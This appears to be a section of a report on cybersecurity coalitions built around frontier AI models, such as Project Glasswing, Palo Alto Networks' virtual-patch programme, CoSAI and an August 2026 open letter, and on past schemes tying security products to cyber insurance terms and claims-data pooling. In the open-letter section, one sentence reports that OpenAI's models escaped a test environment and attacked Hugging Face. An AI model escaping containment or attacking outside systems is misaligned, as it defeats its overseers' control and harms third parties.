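In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, without naming any. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The first members had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. The number of flaws found, like the 45 million findings at EY's client, doesn't measure how much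 risk has been removed.

Since then Glasswing has come to resemble a class of customer more than a coalition. On 6 October Anthropic announced that members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the models' safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Members enter its highest tier, Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), they need no new approval for current models, while Anthropic and the US government review every other applicant for that tier in depth.

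By early December Anthropic had published the conditions in some detail. An organisation in the top tier can have up to 25 approved users. It must carry out background checks, use phishing-resistant logins and manage the devices its staff work on. Unless it has an exemption, it must also let Anthropic retain its data to look for misuse. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It is unclear how far these conditions bind an early member such as Microsoft, since Glasswing members keep their existing terms for the models they already use.

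These conditions would hinder an insurer. Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own code and systems, so an insurer that wanted to scan its policyholders' software would have to apply separately. Anthropic also warned in October that organisations whose main business is not defence might not qualify. An insurer could more easily buy scan results from an approved security vendor. Anthropic was accepting applications for such services in October, and by December it was also accepting them for some products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

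Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work. In December it was still deciding who got access, with the US government involved at the top tier. Anthropic's control over access has not been complete. *Mythos AI and what it means for insurers*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, says Anthropic was investigating reports that a "handful" of unauthorised users had got in through a private online forum. Anthropic has also disclosed that the US government once issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

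### Palo Alto Networks' alliance of consulting firms

Palo Alto Networks announced its Frontier AI Alliance on 17 April, six days before CrowdStrike launched QuiltWorks. Gammeri (2026), in *The AI Ecosystem Edge*, names Accenture, Deloitte, IBM, NTT DATA and PwC as the first members. The alliance divides the work much as QuiltWorks does. Unit 42, Palo Alto's threat research and consulting arm, looks for weaknesses, and the partners fix them and install Palo Alto's products.

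Eight more firms joined in May, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Frontier* (2026). Accenture, IBM, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro now belong to both this alliance and QuiltWorks, so a client that hires one of them could get a similar service built on either vendor's software. Both vendors also use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The client's choice may well depend on which vendor's products it already owns. Palo Alto has published no admission standard for the alliance, so a client can infer little from a firm's membership about how well that firm repairs systems.

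### From a newly found flaw to a protected customer

In August Palo Alto launched the Critical Defense Program for equipment whose owners cannot fix security flaws quickly. The Compare the Cloud article *Axis Communications joins Palo Alto Networks programme* gives the example of Axis, whose network cameras are used in airports and government buildings. Installing new software on them often requires a maintenance window of days or weeks. In the meantime, Palo Alto offers a "virtual patch", a rule in the customer's firewall that blocks the traffic an attacker would use to exploit the flaw. The rule leaves the flaw in the camera but stops attacks that have to pass through the firewall.

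In this example, an invented flaw lets an attacker take control of a hospital's security camera by typing in an overlong user name. The steps below follow the description in Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI*, with gaps filled in from the usual practice for reporting flaws.

1. A researcher finds the flaw, perhaps with a frontier model, and tells the camera's maker privately.
2. The maker's engineers reproduce the attack and start work on a permanent fix.
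3. The maker, as a member of the programme, gives Palo Alto the details under an embargo, which obliges Palo Alto to keep them secret for the time being.
4. Palo Alto writes a rule that recognises an overlong user name on its way to this type of camera, and sends the rule to its customers' firewalls.
5. The hospital's firewall blocks any such attack. Palo Alto passes anonymised data about real attempts back to the maker, which can then decide which of its flaws to fix first.
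6. The maker releases the fix, and the hospital installs it when it can take the cameras offline.

Palo Alto says it can have protection in place within hours of a flaw's discovery. Palo Alto Networks' *Harnessing AI for Prevention* (2026) compares this with the usual wait, which it calculates as follows:

*Total exposure = maker's time to release a patch + customer's time to install it*

Makers often take 30 to 90 days and customers take 55 days on average, for a total of 85 to 145 days. Attackers can exploit 29% of flaws within 24 hours of publication, according to a study by the security firm VulnCheck that Palo Alto cites.

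The formula slightly overstates how long ordinary patching leaves the hospital exposed. While the maker works on a fix in secret, the hospital is in danger only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. If nobody does, the danger starts when the maker publishes the fix and lasts about 55 days. But frontier models make independent discovery more likely, because an attacker's model can examine the same software as the researcher's. The 30 to 90 days before publication are therefore less safe than they used to be, which makes a virtual patch during that time more useful.

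This process works only if few people know about the flaw before customers have protection. Anyone who learns the details at step 3 could attack every unprotected camera of that type. The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that know. If each of 10 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw before the embargo ends, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 organisations, it is about 40%.

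The virtual patch can also reveal the flaw it protects against. An attacker who buys the same firewall and sees that it blocks overlong user names sent to one type of camera knows where to look for the flaw. Palo Alto says its "vaulted protection" blocks attacks without disclosing sensitive details of the flaw, but it has not publicly explained how.

Health-ISAC, one of the members that Palo Alto Networks announced in August, is an information sharing and analysis centre through which hospitals and other health organisations exchange warnings. It could tell Palo Alto which equipment hospitals find hardest to patch, and it could warn hospitals once an embargo ends. If it passed embargoed details to all its members, it would defeat the purpose of the embargo. Palo Alto has not said what information Health-ISAC will receive or when.

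Hospitals that use another vendor's firewalls get no virtual patch from the programme, even if they own the same cameras. Palo Alto delivers the early protection through a new security service for its own firewalls and cloud network product, so the makers' information helps it sell its products. Montenegro (2026), in *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*, stresses that virtual patches are temporary and raises the issues of "remediation debt" and switching costs. For example, a hospital whose firewall covers 200 open flaws may feel little urgency about repairing them, and changing vendor would expose them all.

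Palo Alto often finds flaws in open-source software itself. Its tool NOVA, which uses frontier models, checked 3,915 projects in two months and reported 14,090 flaws, by Palo Alto's count. It rated nearly 40% of them high or critical. Volunteers maintain many such projects and cannot repair flaws at that rate. Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative that coordinates repairs, has joined the programme, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in model credits to address the same problem.

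### CoSAI's published rules

No single company has the final say over decisions at the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). OASIS introduced the coalition in July 2024, well before Mythos Preview, with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as its leading sponsors (OASIS, 2024). A year later it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

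According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, each sponsor has one voting representative on the governing board, so Google has the same vote as a much smaller sponsor. CoSAI's technical committee also has one voting representative. The board approves official publications and oversees the budget. People from outside the sponsors can contribute work and become maintainers, who review contributions and prepare releases.

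Under OASIS's rules, a board can change its project's scope only by a special majority. OASIS's *Special Majority* defines this for technical committees as yes votes from at least two thirds of the voting members and no votes from at most a quarter. If CoSAI's board uses the same definition and has 12 members, it could change the scope by 8 votes to 3 but not by 8 votes to 4.

CoSAI (2024) publishes documents and data under a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY 4.0) and code and models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone reuse the work commercially if they credit it. Contributors must confirm that they hold the rights to what they submit, and companies keep control of anything they don't submit. Google, for instance, can choose whether to contribute any of its own AI security framework.

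CoSAI is developing a checklist and a scorecard for the security of AI products. Under CoSAI's licences, an underwriter could build them into an application form without joining CoSAI or asking permission.

The company-led programmes publish much less about how they make decisions. Anthropic states what users must do to get and keep access, but mentions no vote for Glasswing members on admitting others or on what the group does next. Palo Alto's page for the Critical Defense Program mentions no fees, votes or admission criteria. It also doesn't address who owns a virtual patch Palo Alto builds from a maker's confidential details, or whether the maker may give the same details to CrowdStrike. Private contracts may well cover these points.

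CoSAI also does much of its work in public repositories, where nobody could safely discuss an unrepaired flaw. Its charter concentrates on protecting AI systems and leaves out the use of AI to generate malware or phishing messages, although one of CoSAI's four workstreams helps defenders decide what to invest in as AI makes attackers more capable. A hospital worried about its cameras this month would get more from Palo Alto's firewall rule than from anything CoSAI's board could approve in that time.

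### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 organisations published an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counts nearly 130 signatories, and TechInformed reported more than 150 by early September. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several major banks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, also signed, about six weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the company.

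OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* carries the full text, which sets out tasks for four groups:

- **Every organisation** should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and protect systems it cannot patch in some other way.
- **Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners** should test defences continuously against frontier AI, share threat intelligence and help operators of critical infrastructure to install tools and check repairs.
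- **Governments** should coordinate the response to attacks, pay for defence at essential services that lack money or staff, and widen access to defensive AI.
- **Frontier AI companies** should provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help.

The signatories make no enforceable commitment to any of this. According to the Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, the letter gives no specific amounts of money. It also sets no deadlines and names nobody to check progress. "Significant funding" could mean $1 million or $1 billion, and an AI company that gave nothing would not break a promise to anyone in particular.

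The letter might still have some legal effect. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review suggest that it may change what counts as "reasonable safeguards", the standard against which a company's security may be judged after a breach. A claimant could argue that over 150 organisations, including the defendant's own suppliers, had warned of the danger in August. This is a prediction, and a court might give little weight to a letter with such general advice.

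Insurers have no task of their own in the letter. They could follow its advice by improving their own defences, but the signatories did not ask them to share claims data or offer better terms to clients that follow its recommendations.

### What is missing without insurers

Much of this work doesn't need insurers. Researchers, software makers and security vendors have all the information needed to write a firewall rule that protects against a flaw. Telling insurers about the flaw during an embargo would make a leak more likely without adding anyone who could write the fix. Anthropic can also decide which software is critical enough to scan first, and CoSAI can write a good security checklist, without an insurer's help.

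The data these coalitions share doesn't show which attacks cost the most. Palo Alto's telemetry shows how often attackers try to exploit a flaw. Suppose its firewalls block 10,000 attempts on a hospital's cameras and only 50 on its admissions software. If the camera attackers want to send spam and the admissions attackers want to shut the hospital for a week, the hospital should secure the admissions software first. An insurer's claims data would show which kind of attack causes larger losses. The open letter's signatories want security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These measures are sensible, but a finance director also needs to know how much money the work is likely to save.

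The coalitions also don't charge companies more for having weak security. They charge for models, software and consulting, so a company that ignores their advice saves money until an attack succeeds. An insurer can charge that company higher annual premiums. Browne Jacobson expects insurers to respond to the risk of widespread attacks with higher retentions (the part of a loss that the client bears), stricter security conditions and lower limits for events that hit many clients at once.

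Vendors and insurers would need to talk to each other about virtual patches even if they never shared an undisclosed flaw. Suppose the hospital's cyber policy has a failure-to-patch condition. The hospital can't take its cameras offline, so it relies on a virtual patch in its firewall for two months, and then an attacker gets in by a route that the virtual patch didn't cover. Palo Alto would regard the virtual patch as a responsible temporary measure, but the insurer might regard the camera as unpatched. Unless the policy specifies whether a virtual patch meets the condition, the hospital will find out only when it makes a claim.

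## Earlier programmes that linked security products to insurance terms

Security companies and insurers were tying better cover to particular products eight years before QuiltWorks. In 2018 Allianz offered improved policies to companies that used Cisco and Apple technology. In 2019 the broker Marsh started Cyber Catalyst, in which a panel of insurers identified security products they considered effective. In 2021 Google Cloud launched its Risk Protection Program, with an insurance policy that only its customers could buy. The organisers of these programmes published more about who assessed what, and how buyers would benefit, than CrowdStrike has about QuiltWorks.

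| Programme | Who judged security | What reached the insurer | What the buyer could get | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Apple, Aon and Allianz (2018) | Allianz judged the products; Aon assessed the buyer | Findings from Aon's assessment | Lower or waived deductible; cover for lost income | Unclear |
| Cyber Catalyst (2019) | Eight insurers voted on products | Vendors' evidence about their own products | Possible better terms, negotiated case by case | Second group of products in January 2021; apparently no third |
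| Risk Protection Program (2021) | Google's tool checked the buyer's cloud settings | A report that the buyer chose to send | A policy reserved for Google Cloud customers | Expanded in 2025 with a different set of insurers |

### Cisco, Apple, Aon and Allianz

In 2018 insurers had only a few years of data on cyber losses, compared with decades on car accidents, so they set cyber premiums high to allow for the uncertainty, as SecurityWeek explained at the time. Cisco had said in June 2017 that it was working with large insurers on a way to offer its customers stronger policies. Apple, Cisco, the broker Aon and the insurer Allianz announced the result on 5 February 2018 (Apple, 2018).

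Cisco described the offer as a sequence. Aon's security staff first examined a company's defences and recommended improvements. The company then installed Cisco Ransomware Defense, a bundle of email, device and web protection, and gave its staff iPhones, iPads or Macs. After that it could qualify for a policy from Allianz's corporate insurance arm, and if malware struck, it could call on response teams from Cisco and Aon. The offer was open to US companies first. (Apple's announcement was looser about the products and said "and/or", so a company using only one of the two brands might have qualified.)

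Allianz decided that the products justified better terms. It had a commercial reason to be generous, since Cisco and Apple could introduce it to many customers. Apple's announcement included no test results or loss figures from Allianz's evaluation. But Allianz also had a reason to be careful, since it would have to pay the claims if it was wrong.

The main benefit was a lower deductible, or in certain cases none. Customers might also be able to count the cost of some security products towards the deductible when they made a claim, according to an account published by the law firm Anderson Kill. For example, if a company with a $250,000 deductible lost $1 million to ransomware, its insurer would normally pay $750,000. The insurer would pay the full $1 million if the deductible were waived, or $790,000 if $40,000 of security software counted towards it. (The figures in this and later examples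 are invented.)

The company gets this money only if it has a claim. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the waiver is worth 0.02 × $250,000, or $5,000 a year. The software credit is worth $800 a year, too little to justify spending $40,000 on software. Terms like these might persuade a company already planning to buy security software to choose Cisco's, but they give a company that has neglected its security little reason to improve it. A waived deductible also brings back some moral hazard, because the company no longer bears the first part of its loss.

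Allianz learned about each buyer from Aon's assessment. Neither Cisco's nor Apple's account of the launch mentions sending Allianz telemetry afterwards. If Allianz received none, it would have had trouble detecting a later decline in a buyer's security, much as it would with a questionnaire.

It is unclear how many companies bought the policy, whether they claimed less than others, or when the four partners stopped offering it. Three years later, Allianz was designing another policy, this one centred on Google's cloud.

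### Cyber Catalyst

Marsh set out to replace a single insurer's opinion of its own partners' products with that of a panel of insurers, and to let any vendor apply. It recruited Allianz, AXIS, AXA XL, Beazley, CFC, Munich Re, Sompo International and Zurich North America. Microsoft gave technical advice, but neither it nor Marsh had a vote.

Vendors could enter two products a year in Cyber Catalyst for free. According to Marsh's *Frequently Asked Questions* for vendors, the application had to include results showing that the product worked, case studies, marketing material and supporting evidence such as independent reviews. The insurers discarded ineligible products, shortlisted some of the rest and interviewed their vendors. Marsh's *Cyber Catalyst Vendor Information Pack* says the interviews could be in person or online. Successful vendors signed Marsh's legal agreement before using the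 Cyber Catalyst name.

The insurers applied six criteria, which Marsh's *Frequently Asked Questions* for buyers defines roughly as follows:

- **Reduction of cyber risk:** the product addresses a major threat, such as a data breach, extortion or an interruption to business.
- **Key performance metrics:** it can measure and report on things that make attacks less frequent or less severe.
- **Viability:** customers have already used it successfully.
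- **Efficiency:** customers can install it and manage it properly.
- **Flexibility:** it suits many kinds of company.
- **Distinguishing features:** it does something that similar products do not.

Each insurer voted independently, and a product needed at least six of the eight votes (Marsh, *CrowdStrike Falcon Complete*, 2019). Vendors submitted more than 150 products in the first round, and Marsh (2019) announced 17 winners in September, roughly one in nine. Two were CrowdStrike services: Falcon Complete, in which CrowdStrike staff run the Falcon software for the client, and a service that tests a client's defences by imitating a real attacker. In the second round, vendors submitted more than 90 products, and Marsh (2021) named 15 winners, about one in six.

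The panel was selective, but it relied heavily on evidence that the vendors had chosen. The insurers had long experience of paying claims, but Marsh's description of the procedure doesn't mention them pooling their claims records to check whether a product's users had fewer losses than other companies. Two of the criteria, flexibility and distinguishing features, concern a product's market more than the losses it prevents. One insurer liked the warranty that came with Falcon Complete, under which CrowdStrike would pay up to $1 million after a breach. The warranty is a good reason for a client to buy the product and suggests that CrowdStrike is confident in it, but it isn't evidence of how often breaches happen.

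The technology research and advisory firm Forrester criticised the programme before the first round had finished. *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* called it a promotional campaign for insurers and vendors, and pointed out that a company isn't safer for buying a product unless it installs and runs it well. Forrester also expected the winners to be products that buyers would have shortlisted anyway. Marsh's own offer to vendors supports the first criticism, since it included more visibility and "exposure to insurers' customer base".

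The insurers addressed Forrester's point about installation by agreeing an "implementation principle" with the vendor for each winner, which a client had to follow to be considered for better terms. These principles varied a good deal in strictness. For FireEye's device protection, Marsh listed installing the software on every machine in the client's network domain and applying patches within a week of release. For CrowdStrike's attack-testing service, Marsh asked only that the client have "plans to endeavor to remediate" critical findings within three months. An insurer could check the FireEye requirements against records, but would struggle to prove that a CrowdStrike client had no such plans.

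Even the FireEye rule now looks slow compared with the NCSC's advice to respond within hours. A rule written into a yearly programme is hard to tighten that quickly.

Marsh told clients that no discounts or policy enhancements had been agreed and that each client would have to negotiate with an insurer. Marsh did prepare wording with each of the eight insurers for improvements they "might offer" to its clients. This would have saved some drafting in a negotiation, but a client could install a winning product, follow the principle exactly and still get no discount or better cover. Under the programme's disclaimer, the designation did not guarantee performance, and neither Marsh nor the insurers accepted liability for it.

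The insurers expected to review the winners every year. Marsh said in January 2021 that the programme was entering its third year, but no third group of winners seems to have followed. Marsh's current list for 2019 has 13 products instead of 17. The missing four are both FireEye products, Trustwave's database protection and Zingbox's protection for connected devices. Marsh gives no reason for the removals, although clients that chose a product because of its designation would probably want one. The insurers may not have changed their view of any of these products. Palo Alto Networks bought Zingbox in 2019, for example, and products often disappear or change name after a takeover.

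### Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program

In Google's programme, an insurer looked at how a customer had set up its systems instead of which products it had bought. The programme, which Allianz Commercial (2021) announced on 2 March 2021, had two parts. Risk Manager was a Google tool that measured a customer's security in the cloud, and Cloud Protection + was a cyber policy that Allianz and Munich Re designed for customers in the programme.

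Risk Manager compared a customer's cloud with the CIS Benchmark, a set of secure settings published by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. It might show that anyone on the internet could open a folder of payroll records. The customer could see the resulting report before sending it to the two insurers from within the tool, according to Google Cloud's *Risk Protection Program*. Google charged nothing extra for Risk Manager. The insurers used the report to decide whether the customer qualified, and the customer's broker handled the price. Dark Reading's *Google Partners With Insurers to Create Risk Protection Program* describes the same division of work.

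At first only US customers could buy the policy, PropertyCasualty360 (2021) reported. Atlas Magazine's *Google Cloud, AGCS and Munich Re to launch a cyber insurance* adds that it was for companies with turnover between $500 million and $5 billion, and that the two insurers would share losses of up to $50 million equally.

This improved on the earlier programmes because an underwriter could see that the payroll folder was closed, without having to trust the memory of whoever filled in the application. A Cyber Catalyst designation would only have shown that the company owned a well-regarded product. But Risk Manager was a tool for cloud risks, and much of a company's exposure may be elsewhere. A clean report on a manufacturer's cloud storage, for example, reveals little about the old computer that controls its production line.

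Letting customers decide whether to share the report also creates a problem. Companies with good reports will want to send them to insurers, and companies with bad reports will prefer not to. Insurers may then treat a missing report as a bad sign, so even a company with a middling report does better by sending it. This can leave companies with little choice about sharing, even though it is officially voluntary.

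In 2025, Google Cloud brought Beazley, Chubb and two parts of Munich Re into the programme. One of those parts, HSB, concentrates on smaller businesses. Wells (2025), in *Google Cloud expands Risk Protection Program across EMEA*, reported in May that the programme had reached more than 30 markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Availability depends on the insurer and the country. Chubb's *Google Cloud Risk Protection Program* lists the US, Canada, Australia, France and the UK among its launch countries.

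A newer tool, Cyber Insurance Hub, now produces the reports in real time. SiliconANGLE's *Chubb teams with Google Cloud to modernize cyber insurance* (2025) describes the aim as offering customers discounted cover based on their actual security. Google no longer names Allianz among the insurers, and it is unclear why.

The newer policies also explicitly cover some AI losses. Chubb offers Google Cloud customers affirmative AI cover and cover for attacks that use quantum computers. The Stack's *Beazley and Chubb join Munich Re in “risk protection program”* connects the AI cover with Google's 2023 promise to protect customers against certain legal claims over its AI.

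Google may also have money at stake. Google Cloud discloses that it receives no fee for introducing customers to insurers or brokers, but that an affiliate may reinsure part of the risk in return for part of the premium. If it does, Google would lose money when its tool gave good marks to badly protected customers, which is a much better incentive than a vendor has when it only receives a designation. It is unclear how much risk, if any, the affiliate carries.

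### Rules against rebates

All these programmes had to comply with US insurance law, which restricts what an insurer or broker can give a customer. Insurance in the US is regulated mainly by the states, and nearly all of them prohibit rebating, which means offering a person something of value not mentioned in the policy to persuade them to buy it. The usual example is an agent who gives the customer part of the commission.

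States introduced rules against rebates so that customers with similar risks would pay similar prices, however hard they bargained. Regulators also worried that insurers and agents would compete with gifts until insurers could no longer afford to pay claims. Those reasons still make some sense, but the rules were awkward for cyber insurance. If a broker earns $30,000 in commission on a $200,000 policy and gives the client $10,000 of monitoring software, a strict reading of the law treats the software as a $10,000 rebate, even though it might well prevent a claim.

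A benefit written into the policy is usually safer. If Allianz's policy provided for a lower deductible when a client used certain products, the client received what the contract promised. Google's free Risk Manager was probably safe as well, because Google isn't an insurer and the tool's price didn't depend on buying cover. An insurer that gives its clients security software, or pays part of the price, comes much closer to breaking the rules.

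In December 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common rules, changed its model Unfair Trade Practices Act to deal with this. Under the amended model, an insurer or broker can provide a product or service free or at a reduced price if it relates to the insurance and is mainly intended for one of several listed purposes. These include preventing or reducing losses, monitoring risk, teaching customers about risk and helping them after a loss, so security monitoring for a cyber policyholder clearly qualifies.

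Under the model, the cost of the service must be reasonable compared with the customer's premium or cover. The provider must also use written, objective criteria to decide who gets the service, without discriminating unfairly. For a client paying $200,000 in premium, monitoring worth $15,000 would probably qualify, but rebuilding the client's network for $150,000 probably wouldn't. The model sets no percentage, so cases between those two are open to argument.

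It also lets an insurer run a trial of a service for up to a year if the insurer believes in good faith that the service meets the test but does not yet have the evidence. The insurer must first notify the regulator, which has 21 days to object. This could suit a scan by a frontier AI model, which is too new to have a record of reducing claims, though a year may not be long enough to produce one.

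A model law has no legal force until a state adopts it. Many states have adopted the 2020 changes or similar ones, but the details differ, so an insurer offering the same software nationwide still has to check each state's rules.

### Whether security measures reduce claims

The programmes assumed that insurers know which security measures prevent losses. Some have since tried to find out from their claims records. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later experience of cyber incidents. For each measure it calculated a ratio:

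*incident rate of companies without the measure ÷ incident rate of companies with it*

Hardening, which means changing a system's settings to close off routes an attacker could use, had the highest ratio, between five and six. Companies that had not hardened their systems were therefore five to six times as likely to have an incident as those that had. Patching serious flaws within seven days had a ratio of about two. Multifactor authentication, where staff need a second proof of identity to log in, had a ratio of only 1.4, even though insurers had made it nearly compulsory.

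Coalition used outside scans, so it did not have to rely on clients' own descriptions of their security. Its 2024 *Cyber Claims Report* found that policyholders with a particular type of Cisco firewall device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as those without. Allianz's 2018 offer did not include this device, but the finding suggests caution about basing insurance terms on a vendor's name, because security products can have flaws and one that was good in 2018 may increase risk five years later.

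None of these comparisons shows how much of the difference a measure caused. As with Resilience's finding about Falcon users, careful companies may be more likely to adopt the measure. This selection bias can be large enough to make an ineffective product look highly effective.

Imagine 1,000 companies, half careful and half careless. Each year 1% of the careful ones and 4% of the careless ones make a claim. A vendor sells a product that does nothing at all to 400 of the careful companies and 100 of the careless ones. The numbers of claims to expect are:

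| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the product | 400 | 100 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.6% |
| Without the product | 100 | 400 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 3.4% |

Companies without the product are about twice as likely to claim, and an honest analyst could report that it "halves" the risk.

The bias can also make security look less effective than it is, because companies often buy better security just after an attack or because they are obvious targets. Insurers can further distort the comparison by refusing some applicants. If an insurer turns away most companies without multifactor authentication, the few it accepts are likely to be strong in other respects. They will make fewer claims than ordinary companies without it would, so the benefit of multifactor authentication will look smaller. This could partly explain the ratio of 1.4.

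Analysts can reduce these problems by comparing companies of the same size and industry, but they can't adjust for carefulness that nobody recorded. Insurers can make a better comparison when they introduce a new requirement. If a rule takes effect in January and policies renew throughout the year, clients that renew in January have to comply months before clients that renew in September. The renewal date has little to do with how careful a company is, so fewer claims among the January clients during those months would be fairly good evidence that the requirement works. A large insurer could make this comparison with records it already has.

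Other evidence also suggests that basic measures matter. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites Identity Theft Resource Center figures on six US breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people. According to those figures, the companies could have prevented four of the six with multifactor authentication. This judgement was made in hindsight, and the attackers might have found another way in, but multifactor authentication would very likely have made a difference in at least one of the four.

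### Whether insurers change what their clients do

Insurers can take credit for an effective security measure only if the client would not have adopted it anyway. Research on whether insurers change what clients do has been fairly discouraging. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) read the pricing documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security would often have paid the same premium. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for particular security measures.

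MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, concluded that insurance was doing less to improve security than governments and businesses had hoped. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, had already looked for reasons in the market. A large one is competition, because an insurer that insists on a costly security measure may lose the client to a rival that doesn't, and the broker has a strong incentive to find that rival.

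Insurers can reply that this research describes the market before ransomware losses forced them to raise prices sharply and become more selective about clients. Marlin (2022), in a written statement published by the US Department of Labor, reported that the average annual price increase had reached 133% in December 2021 and was still about 60% in the second quarter of 2022. Clients with strong security typically faced smaller increases, which gave companies an incentive to improve their security. Companies that risked losing their cover altogether had a stronger incentive. But even clients that had never made a claim were paying more each year, so a finance director might not have noticed any reward for good security. Marlin also expected competition to return as insurers grew more confident, and competition had previously weakened their demands on clients.

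Marsh replied by pointing to seat belts, airbags and sprinklers as safety measures that insurers had helped to spread. Sprinklers are the best of these examples, because an insurer can inspect a building, see that they are installed and rely on them for years. Cyber insurers have a harder job because attackers look for ways around whatever defence has become standard.

Pain and Romanosky wrote the most recent account, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, and are more positive than the older research. They say underwriting has improved clients' basic security, and that insurance pays close to 70% of the cost of incidents at small and medium-sized policyholders in the US, Canada and the UK. Brokers' data also show that 92% of the possible losses clients reported fell within their cyber cover. These are good reasons to buy insurance, but the two figures don't measure how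 many losses it prevents.

Even this sympathetic report describes insurers' larger role in raising security standards as "yet to be fully realised", especially among smaller companies, few of which buy cyber insurance. Most insurers still can't see enough of what happens inside a client's systems to assess the risk accurately. Clients often don't use the preventive services that come with their policies. Some don't know about them or lack the staff to use them, and others fear that what the insurer learns will raise their premium or reduce their cover.

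Pain and Romanosky recommend that insurers work with security and IT vendors to get frequent data on clients' weaknesses. Google's programme and QuiltWorks both move towards this. More data would help insurers, but it could make clients with weaknesses to hide even less willing to take part, unless the insurer promised not to use the data against them. That promise would make the insurer's pricing less accurate, and the insurer would have to decide whether getting more clients to accept help was worth the lost accuracy.

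## How insurers pool incident and claims data, and what competition law allows

An insurer can use frequent data on a client's weaknesses only if it knows which weaknesses lead to claims, and few insurers have enough claims to work this out alone. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) reports that data linking a company's security to its chance of a cyber incident remain limited. US insurers reported nearly 50,000 cyber claims for 2024, according to NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025), but a single insurer may see only a handful that involve a particular type of device. That is too few to tell a pattern from chance, and a pool gives every member a larger sample.

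To get that benefit, competing insurers have to share information about their customers and losses, which can look like the start of a cartel. US and European competition law allow a good deal of sharing, as long as each insurer still decides independently on prices, terms and customers.

### CyberAcuView and Moody's steering group

In June 2021 AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers founded CyberAcuView, which they wholly own, to pool their data and expertise on cyber insurance. Six of the seven were among the largest insurers in the market (Carrier Management, 2021). The launch followed a bad year for cyber insurers, who spent 68% of cyber premiums on claims in 2020, up from 45% in 2019, according to IA Magazine's *7 Major Carriers Form Company to Tackle Cyber Risk*. The average payment on a closed claim under a standalone cyber policy had more than doubled,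 to $358,000.

CyberAcuView collects and analyses its members' data and writes data standards, which are needed because insurers describe the same event differently. After a ransomware attack stops a factory, one insurer may record "ransomware", another "business interruption" and a third "unpatched software". All three are right, but nobody can count ransomware claims across their records until the insurers agree to record the type of attack, how the attacker got in and the kind of loss separately. It is unclear which fields CyberAcuView's members now contribute and how it anonymises the data.

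CyberAcuView's founders chose leaders with good connections in government. MSSP Alert's *Cyber insurance underwriters launch risk mitigation company* names Monica Lindeen, a former president of the NAIC, and James Schweitzer, an FBI veteran who had helped run the insurance industry's anti-fraud bureau. The company has since worked with PERILS, a Swiss company that estimates insurers' combined losses from catastrophes, on figures for large US cyber events.

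Liberty Mutual belongs to both CyberAcuView and QuiltWorks. CrowdStrike has announced that claims data will feed back into QuiltWorks, but Liberty Mutual would presumably need permission from CyberAcuView's other owners before sharing any of its pooled data.

Moody's, which sells models of catastrophe losses, convenes a different kind of group, which carries out research, develops tools for assessing cyber risk and runs events to educate the market. *Cyber Industry Steering Group* lists six members: Moody's itself, the insurers Ascot and AXIS, the reinsurer Munich Re, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and Bitsight, which rates companies' security by scanning them from outside. Moody's description of the group mentions no shared claims database.

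The group concentrates on accumulation risk, for which past claims are a poor guide because very large cyber events have been rare. To estimate what a week-long cloud outage would cost an insurer, a modeller needs to know which policyholders depend on that cloud and how much each would lose per day. Bitsight's scans can help identify those policyholders, and insurers' records can help estimate their losses. But Moody's sells a cyber model and invested $250 million in Bitsight in 2021, so it has a commercial interest in the market adopting its methods. CyberAcuView's owners also have their own interests, chiefly in keeping claims down and the market profitable.

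### One claim in a pool

Verisk, the data company whose ISO unit drafts standard policy forms, runs a pool that is better documented than CyberAcuView's. Verisk's *Cyber Data Exchange* (2020) lists the amounts that insurers report for each claim, including the number of records exposed, the sums paid and held in reserve, and the length of any business interruption. Members see summaries by year, industry, type of cover, revenue range and policy limit range. An insurer can see summaries only of the data elements it reports, so one that doesn't report the length of business interruptions can't see the average length.

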